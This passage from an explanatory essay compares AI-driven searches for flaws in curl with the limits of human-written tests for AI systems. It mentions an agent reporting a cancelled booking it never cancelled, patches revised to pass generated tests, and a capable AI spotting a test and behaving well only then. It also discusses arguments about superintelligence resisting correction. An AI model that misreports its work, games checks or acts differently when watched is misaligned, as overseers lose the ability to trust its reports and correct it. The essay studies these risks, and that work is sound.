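The other 21 to 26 flaws entered the code after May 2024, at a rate of about ten a year. This is a minimum, since people will presumably find more. The curl project published only 11 vulnerabilities in 2024 and nine in 2025, so programmers were probably adding flaws at least as fast as people were finding and removing them, which is consistent with the table of releases.

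| Release | Date | Vulnerabilities now known in it |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4.0 | October 2023 | 54 |
| 8.8.0 | May 2024 | 57 |
| 8.12.0 | February 2025 | 57 |
| 8.18.0 | January 2026 | 58 |
| 8.20.0 | April 2026 | 46 |
| 8.21.0 | June 2026 | 33 |
| 8.22.0 | September 2026 | 21 |
| 8.23.0 | October 2026 | 0 |

From 2023 to the start of 2026, the number of flaws present barely changed, although the yearly count of published vulnerabilities halved. The count therefore fell because people were finding fewer of the flaws that existed.

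The drop since January is partly due to a shrinking backlog, because the maintainers have fixed dozens of flaws. But people have also had less time to find flaws in the newer releases, and any release looks flawless on the day it comes out. The count of zero for version 8.23.0 was out of date within weeks, since OSS-Scanner's five confirmed flaws from November were probably in that version.

The timing of the finds also depends on when the maintainers accept reports. They accepted none in July 2026 so that they could recover from the workload. The September release fixed only nine vulnerabilities and the October release fixed 22, but that difference is weak evidence of a trend.

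### What one scan missed

The Mythos Preview scan of 6 May is the clearest warning against trusting a quiet result. bagder (2026), in *mythos scan of curl 2026-05-06*, reproduces its report (bagder is Stenberg's username on GitHub). The scan had three stages:

1. The model's agents read about 55 source files, or 64,000 of curl's 178,000 lines, looking for memory-safety flaws. They found none.
2. The model sorted curl's 188 earlier CVEs into eight types of mistake and searched the whole program for more of each type.
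3. It extended the checks that had worked. For example, it built curl with five different encryption libraries and compared how they handled seven odd certificates.

The last two stages produced five claims, all about logic flaws. curl's maintainers accepted one, an error in reusing a connection that had switched to encryption partway through. The error dates from version 7.30.0, released in 2013. The model had reproduced some of the rejected claims in working tests, but a test can't show whether a program's documentation already warns users about the behavior.

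Version 8.20.0 had come out a week before the model's scan, so the scan covered nearly the same code. That release is now known to have contained 46 vulnerabilities, and the scan found one of them, about 2%.

Two of the misses were in places the model had checked. The report lists the main HTTP/2 file as clean apart from two minor notes, but September's high-severity flaw was in curl's handling of HTTP/2 uploads. curl dates that flaw to version 8.12.0, so it was already 15 months old at the time of the review, though the mistake may not be in that file. The model also compared the TLS settings that curl checks before reusing a connection, raised a question about one and wrongly judged the rest to be covered. According to OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8932* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, curl failed to compare some client certificate settings, particularly those for the private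 key. This was the connection flaw from 2001, which AISLE reported soon after the review.

The scan found no memory-safety flaws at all, but at least five that curl has since published were in version 8.20.0.

The report's opening may help explain the poor result. It calls curl one of the most fuzzed and audited C programs in existence and concludes that finding anything in the most-used code is unlikely, so the plan was to concentrate on recent changes, obscure protocols and similar areas. Carlini and colleagues had criticised human reviewers for much the same assumption, that somebody must already have checked the important files. The scan was also small, whereas Anthropic had needed about a thousand runs to search OpenBSD.

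Stenberg concluded at the time that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing, because it had done no better on curl than earlier tools. He also concluded that curl still had undiscovered flaws, though new ones were slowly getting harder to find. The record since then strongly supports the second conclusion. One small scan was too little evidence to establish the first, or to show that curl was nearly clean.

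A scan that finds little or nothing, like a crash-rate estimate for a fuzzer, shows only what one searcher can find with a certain amount of effort. AISLE has found more curl vulnerabilities than any other group or person, but it did not come close to finding them all. Of the 33 most recently published flaws in version 8.8.0, curl credits AISLE with 17 and twelve other people or teams with the remaining 16.

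### Are the remaining flaws less serious?

Most of the new finds are minor. Curl rated 27 of those 33 flaws low severity and the other six medium. The high-severity flaw was the first since October 2023, but it came from code less than two years old, so the search through curl's old code has so far found nothing rated high.

The kinds of flaw have changed too. curl marks each vulnerability that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. By February 2025, these made up about 40% of the first 164. In 2026, they made up 14 of 81, or 17%. That was still more memory errors than in 2023 or 2024, when curl published only three each year. Their share fell because searchers found many more logic flaws, so the fall doesn't show that memory errors are running out. Fuzzers with ordinary crash detection could hardly have found the logic flaws, so years of fuzzing without finding them were never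 good evidence that few existed.

Stenberg observes that the AI tools have found new examples of familiar mistakes in curl but no new kind of mistake, which supports Mozilla's position. If that continues, developers will at least know which types of flaw to look for, and the number left may shrink as they work through them. One such type is reusing the wrong connection. The Mythos report counts about 22 earlier CVEs for it, and curl published several more in 2026.

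OSS-Scanner's November results could also be an early sign that vulnerabilities are running out. According to Stenberg, the maintainers classed 80% of the vulnerabilities it reported as ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the reports they had received earlier in the year. But they had just raised their standard for a low-severity vulnerability, which would also increase the share classed as ordinary bugs.

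### How anyone would know

Overlap between searchers would be better evidence than a falling count. Suppose two searchers independently examine the same version of a program. One finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second searcher therefore found half of the flaws on the first's list. If it also found about half of all the flaws in the program, the total is about 30. The two lists together contain 25 different flaws, so about five remain. If only two flaws were on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 150.

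This method, which biologists use to count animals, tends to underestimate the total when searchers share the same blind spots. Two models trained on similar text might find nearly the same flaws and also miss the same ones. The method also works only if both searches finish before anyone fixes the flaws. curl's maintainers rightly fix flaws as reports arrive, but this removes the overlap between searches needed to estimate how many are left.

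Repeating the same search is more practical. Anthropic plans to rescan the projects enrolled in OSS-Scanner from time to time. If later scans of curl find flaws only in newly written code, the scanner has probably found all it can in the old code. Scanning the old code with a different model or method could then show whether it contains flaws the first scanner missed. The results would be easier to interpret if Anthropic disclosed which model it used for each scan.

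### Proving that a flaw is absent

No amount of searching can show that a program has no flaws left, but formal verification can rule out particular kinds of flaw. It proves mathematically that the code has a precisely stated property, such as "this function never writes outside its buffer", for every possible input.

This invented function copies a piece of text:

```c
void save(const char *text, unsigned n) {
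    char buf[16];
    if (n > 16) return;
    for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; i++)
        buf[i] = text[i];
}
```

Inside the loop, `i` is always less than `n`, and the check on the second line of the body means that `n` is at most 16. So `i` is at most 15. `buf` has positions 0 to 15, so every write stays inside it. This holds for all 4.3 billion values of `n`, including any that a fuzzer would never try.

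However, the proof doesn't cover reads. If `text` is shorter than `n`, the function reads past the end of `text`, as OpenSSL did in Heartbleed. To rule this out, someone must either prove that every caller passes the right length or state it as an assumption, in which case the guarantee holds only if the assumption is true.

Real proofs run to thousands of steps, so a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before. The method is well suited to language models because the checker automatically rejects a faulty proof, whoever wrote it, whereas maintainers have to read a model's bug report to learn whether it is true.

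The main obstacle to formal verification used to be labour. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that in some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

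One of these proofs concerns a library for RISC-V, a type of processor. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is a far stronger statement than a billion clean fuzzing runs could support, but each condition in it leaves something out:

- **Single-threaded.** The log-off flaw that o3 found in Linux needed two connections to be active at once.
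- **Test programs.** Like a fuzzing harness, a test program uses a library in certain ways, and other software may use it differently.
- **Up to a set size.** The SQLite text-length flaw appeared only with about two gigabytes of text.
- **Memory error.** The proof does not cover logic flaws.

For curl, the last condition would matter most. A perfect proof of memory safety or a rewrite in a memory-safe language would still have left most of the 81 vulnerabilities of 2026 in place. In the autumn, two groups used AI to rewrite curl in Rust, which is one such language, and one group put the cost at $8,600. Stenberg points out that curl's developers made more than 200 bug fixes during the three weeks or so that one rewrite took, and that the copy lacked them.

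A proof can rule out a logic flaw only if someone writes down the rule that the flaw breaks. For the connection flaw of 2001, the rule might be that curl can reuse a connection only if all its security settings match the new request. If the person writing the rule listed the settings one by one and forgot the private key, as curl's programmers did, the proof would succeed and the flaw would remain. Proofs also don't protect code they don't cover. The errors that Yang and colleagues found in the CompCert compiler were in its unproven parts.

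A proof also applies only to the version of the code that someone proved. curl's developers make about 11 changes a day, and any of them could invalidate a proof. If models can repair proofs cheaply enough to keep up, the checker could reject a change that breaks a proven rule before the change reaches users. Programmers could then no longer add new flaws that break that rule while searchers were still removing the old ones.

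## What do these results say about tests that people write for AI systems?

A proof covers only the rules that someone wrote down, and a handwritten test covers only the cases that someone thought of. Developers use tests to judge AI systems too. Some writers on AI safety argue that tests written by people become less reassuring as the systems become more capable, and they cite computer security as a warning. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

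1. People write tests for the failures they can think of.
2. A stronger searcher finds failures that the testers did not think of.
3. An AI system more capable than its testers will act as such a searcher when it pursues its goals, even if nobody asked it to look for failures.
4. Therefore, passing human-written tests is weak evidence that such a system is safe.

Premise 3 carries the argument from software to AI. A program like curl contains flaws but doesn't look for them.

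### Who makes the argument

Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset*, a wiki page last updated in 2017, compares AI safety to computer security. Just as people who defend computers have to expect intelligent attackers who will look for any flaw, people who work on AI safety have to expect systems that may find "unforeseen clever ways to optimize" whatever they are optimising. A system can do this without being hostile. For example, one told to reduce the number of customer complaints might make a company's complaint form harder to find.

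Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody could control a superintelligence, an AI better than people at almost every mental task, if developers built it with anything like today's methods. One chapter compares the problem with launching space probes, running nuclear reactors and securing computers. In computer security, the danger comes from inputs that ordinary use never produces but an attacker can seek out.

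Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's description of a "gap between before and after". The gap separates the time when an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction from the time when it could do both. The book claims that developers can test their ideas only before the gap, but that the ideas have to work after it, on the first try.

*Security Mindset*, a post by someone who has attacked and defended computer systems professionally since 2000, draws a similar lesson. It argues that a system has a security feature only if somebody deliberately designed it in, and applies this to AI. But a December 2025 review of the book on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, calls its central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Developers might have much better tests by then.

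### Programming tests that accepted wrong answers

Coding benchmarks offer direct evidence on the first two premises. A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks with tests, usually written by people, for checking a model's answers. Researchers have generated extra tests to see how many accepted answers were wrong.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, did this for HumanEval, then a standard benchmark of 164 small Python tasks. Their tool, EvalPlus, had ChatGPT write about 30 inputs for each task and then altered them much as a fuzzer would, for example by removing an item from a list or changing a number by one. This raised the average number of tests per task from about 10 to 764. A correct program for each task served as the oracle, and an answer failed if its output differed from that program's. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%,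 so about 20 of the 145 answers that the original tests had accepted were wrong.

The people who wrote HumanEval had also made mistakes in 18 of its 164 model answers. One of these answers had to reject impossible dates, and it contained this line:

```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

The programmer meant both limits on the day to apply only to the four months with 30 days. But Python groups the first two conditions together, so the line rejects the 31st of every month. None of the original tests exposed this bug, but an automatically generated test did, using the date 31 December 1999.

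SWE-bench is a harder benchmark, in which agents fix real problems in 12 Python projects. The projects' developers wrote the tests when they fixed the same problems. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write more tests. They ran each one on the developers' fix and on the agents' accepted patches, and two researchers examined any differences in the results. One task required a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in x and y. The developers had tested it with both values missing. GPT-4o added a test with only x missing, and one agent's accepted patch stopped with an error.

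UTBoost identified 36 tasks with weak tests and 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had accepted. The new tests exposed 262 of the patches. The researchers apparently found the other 83 only because they also fixed the program that reads the test results, which had been misreading some of them.

Twenty-six of the 36 tasks were in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that 93 professional developers had helped to select. The developers had looked for vague task descriptions and for tests that would reject correct answers. They may have overlooked tests that accepted wrong answers because, like code reviewers who overlook vulnerabilities, they were checking for something else.

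A successor followed in March 2026. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used GPT-5 in four steps:

1. The model reads the problem, the developers' fix and the existing tests, and writes more tests.
2. It loosens any test that insists on a detail of that particular fix, such as the exact wording of an error message.
3. A tool finds related lines of code that the tests don't run, and the model writes tests for them.
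4. The model writes plausible but wrong fixes that pass every test so far, and then writes tests that reject them.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

| Benchmark | Source of new tests | Accepted answers | Rejected by new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-4's answers | EvalPlus | 145 | 20 (14%) |
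| SWE-bench Lite, weakly tested tasks only | UTBoost | 599 | 170 (28%) |
| SWE-bench Verified, weakly tested tasks only | UTBoost | 584 | 92 (16%) |
| SWE-bench Verified, all tasks | UTBoost | 11,041 | 105 (1%) |
| SWE-bench Verified, all tasks | SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 2,184 (20%) |

The last two rows compare two searchers on the same patches. The later one rejected about twenty times as many. It used a newer model and also showed that model the developers' fix. On a sample of 50 tasks, the open model GLM-4.7 exposed wrong patches in 31, as many as GPT-5 did. The method therefore probably explains much of the increase, as it did in some of the searches for software flaws.

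Some of the rejected patches may have been correct. An inspection found that SWE-ABS's tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were too strict, and the researchers corrected them. If they had left those tasks out instead, 1,683 rejections would have remained, or 15%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes another study, in which people examined 77 patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

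These results support the first premise strongly and the second fairly well, but "weak evidence" is too harsh a description of the original tests. About four in five accepted patches passed SWE-ABS's tests. That rate is good enough for a rough comparison of coding agents, but far too low if one wrong answer could cause a disaster.

### Deciding that something has failed

AddressSanitizer can confirm a memory error, and a coding benchmark has a known correct fix for comparison. Many tasks people want AI systems to do have neither an automatic check nor a known correct answer. If a hospital asks a model which of two scanners to buy, the advice could be poor for a reason nobody notices for years, and no tool could flag the mistake when the model makes it.

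In this respect, poor judgement is more like a logic flaw than a memory error. Even logic flaws have been hard to confirm, as Mythos Preview's rejected claims about curl showed.

Some actions by AI systems do leave evidence that a program can check. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) discuss customer service agents. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, so a good checker compares the company's database before and after. Requirements that the task description doesn't mention are easier to miss. For example, an agent may have to ask the customer to confirm before it issues a refund and report back afterwards. A checker will cover those steps only if its writer knows the company's rules.

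### Searching before release

A model is a file, so testers can copy it and run it as often as they can afford, as Anthropic did when it ran about a thousand agents on copies of OpenBSD. A packet that crashes a copy will also crash a real server running the same version. But testers cannot as easily copy the world in which an AI system will work, including the people it will deal with and the powers it will have.

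Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) illustrates this with Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best explanation is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve, built up during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could put a probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth but couldn't reproduce months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky concludes that statistical guarantees from tests fail when the conditions of use differ from those of the test.

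Software testers have a milder version of this problem. Mozilla's harnesses never combined an oversized key with the code that verified signatures, and a clean fuzzing record is weak evidence of how software handles an input that an attacker chooses. But Mozilla's testers could have built the missing harness at any time. A capable AI system might also detect that it is being tested and behave well for that reason, which ordinary software such as curl cannot do.

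### Repair after a failure

The essential fix for Heartbleed was to add one comparison to the code, but AI developers have no similarly simple way to correct a model's goals. Adler describes them as nudging trillions of numbers in a general direction, without being able to specify the goals precisely or ensure that the model keeps them in new settings.

Software flaws can do harm before developers patch them. Attackers were already using the libwebp flaw when Google patched it, but Google could still write the patch and users could still install it. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a failure that leaves nobody able to repair it.

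The ability to make repairs can fail too. NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio from Earth. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive updates. Adler argues similarly that a plan to detect a misaligned AI system early and switch it off would have to work the first time it mattered. But Adler is "a little torn" about this and suspects that some such plan could make the system safer.

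A common objection is that developers will get many tries, because they will build and test many increasingly capable systems before a superintelligence. Yudkowsky replies that an undertaking can include many recoverable mistakes and still have only one outcome. France fought many battles in 1940 but did not get to repeat the campaign with better defences. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, an essay defending the book, answers that AI progress will change the world and the prospects of controlling a superintelligence before one arrives. The commenter therefore thinks the book's certainty requires a sudden break in that progress.

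The history of security flaws can't settle this dispute, because everyone survived those failures. But it shows how slowly trial and error can work. OpenSSL still contained flaws from the 1990s more than a decade after Heartbleed.

### Testers can use AI too

The best reply to the argument may be that people no longer have to think of every test themselves. Fuzzing became mainly a defender's tool, although SQLite's developers first saw it as a threat. Attackers also use fuzzers, but developers can run them on new code before it reaches users. AI developers could likewise run AI-written tests on new systems before releasing them.

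Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, tried this on AtCoder, a programming contest site. OpenAI's Codex agent received each problem and one correct solution, but not the official tests, and wrote a set of test inputs. The researchers ran up to 50 of these inputs per problem on 20,375 programs by human contestants that had passed the official tests, and confirmed errors in 589. They treated an output as correct if eight accepted solutions agreed on it, and withdrew 125 findings after a larger group of solutions disagreed with the eight.

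The official tests were still slightly better overall. They caught 93.6% of the programs with logic errors that AtCoder had originally rejected, while tests written by five agents caught 91.9% to 93.2%. The official tests also caught 1,136 faulty programs that Codex's tests missed. Using official and agent-written tests together would give the best results.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues gave a model the harder job of writing a checker for a task without seeing a correct solution or any agent's attempt. They measured how well the checkers' verdicts matched the official ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The checkers scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, but only 0.47 on a set of command-line tasks. Most of the checkers' mistakes were rejections of correct work, which waste effort but are safer than accepting wrong work. However, many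 of the wrong attempts in the test were correct solutions with a step or a line removed, and a checker that catches those might miss a capable system's more plausible mistakes.

AI-written tests can also repeat the mistakes of the work they check. Wu and colleagues describe a study of 449 coding tasks in which patches had to pass tests written by a model. Of the 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed, 50 failed the benchmark's own hidden tests, as did 58 of the 176 by GPT-4o. If a model misinterprets a problem, the same error can shape both the patch and the test. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) warns of an extreme case, in which the expected answers come from the program that serves as the standard. The answers then always match the program, so an error can survive indefinitely.

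### Failures that people missed and failures beyond them

Mozilla judged that an elite human researcher could have found every Firefox bug it had seen, and Stenberg has not seen AI find a new kind of mistake in curl. Anyone could have thought of testing 31 December. The record contains many failures that people did not think of, but hardly any evidence that they could not have. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 might be an exception, but the companies have not published them.

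If people simply didn't think of a test, more searching will help, and AI can do much of it. If a failure is beyond human understanding, people can't write the test and might not recognise the failure when it happens. The first two premises require only that people missed some failures, so the security record supports them, although it is often unclear whether the later searcher was more able or just searched more. The argument about superintelligence depends much more on failures beyond human understanding, which the record does not test.

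It also leaves premise 3 almost untested, because the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg did not react to the people and models looking for them. The wrong patches in SWE-bench came from AI systems, but they look like ordinary mistakes. SWE-ABS examined 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

There is some evidence that passing a test is less informative when a model has revised its code to pass it. In the study of 449 tasks, the two models later revised their patches using the results of the generated tests, and 22 more patches from each model then passed those tests. But the number of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose by 14 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 13 for GPT-4o. That is more than half of the increase in passing patches, whereas 22% and 33% of the patches that passed at first had failed the hidden tests. The extra patches were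 for tasks that the models had initially got wrong, so a higher error rate is unsurprising.

Revising code until it passes a test is also very different from pursuing an unintended goal in a situation that nobody foresaw. To test premise 3 properly, researchers would need to have people write tests for a system more capable than they are, then use a better oracle to find what those tests missed.
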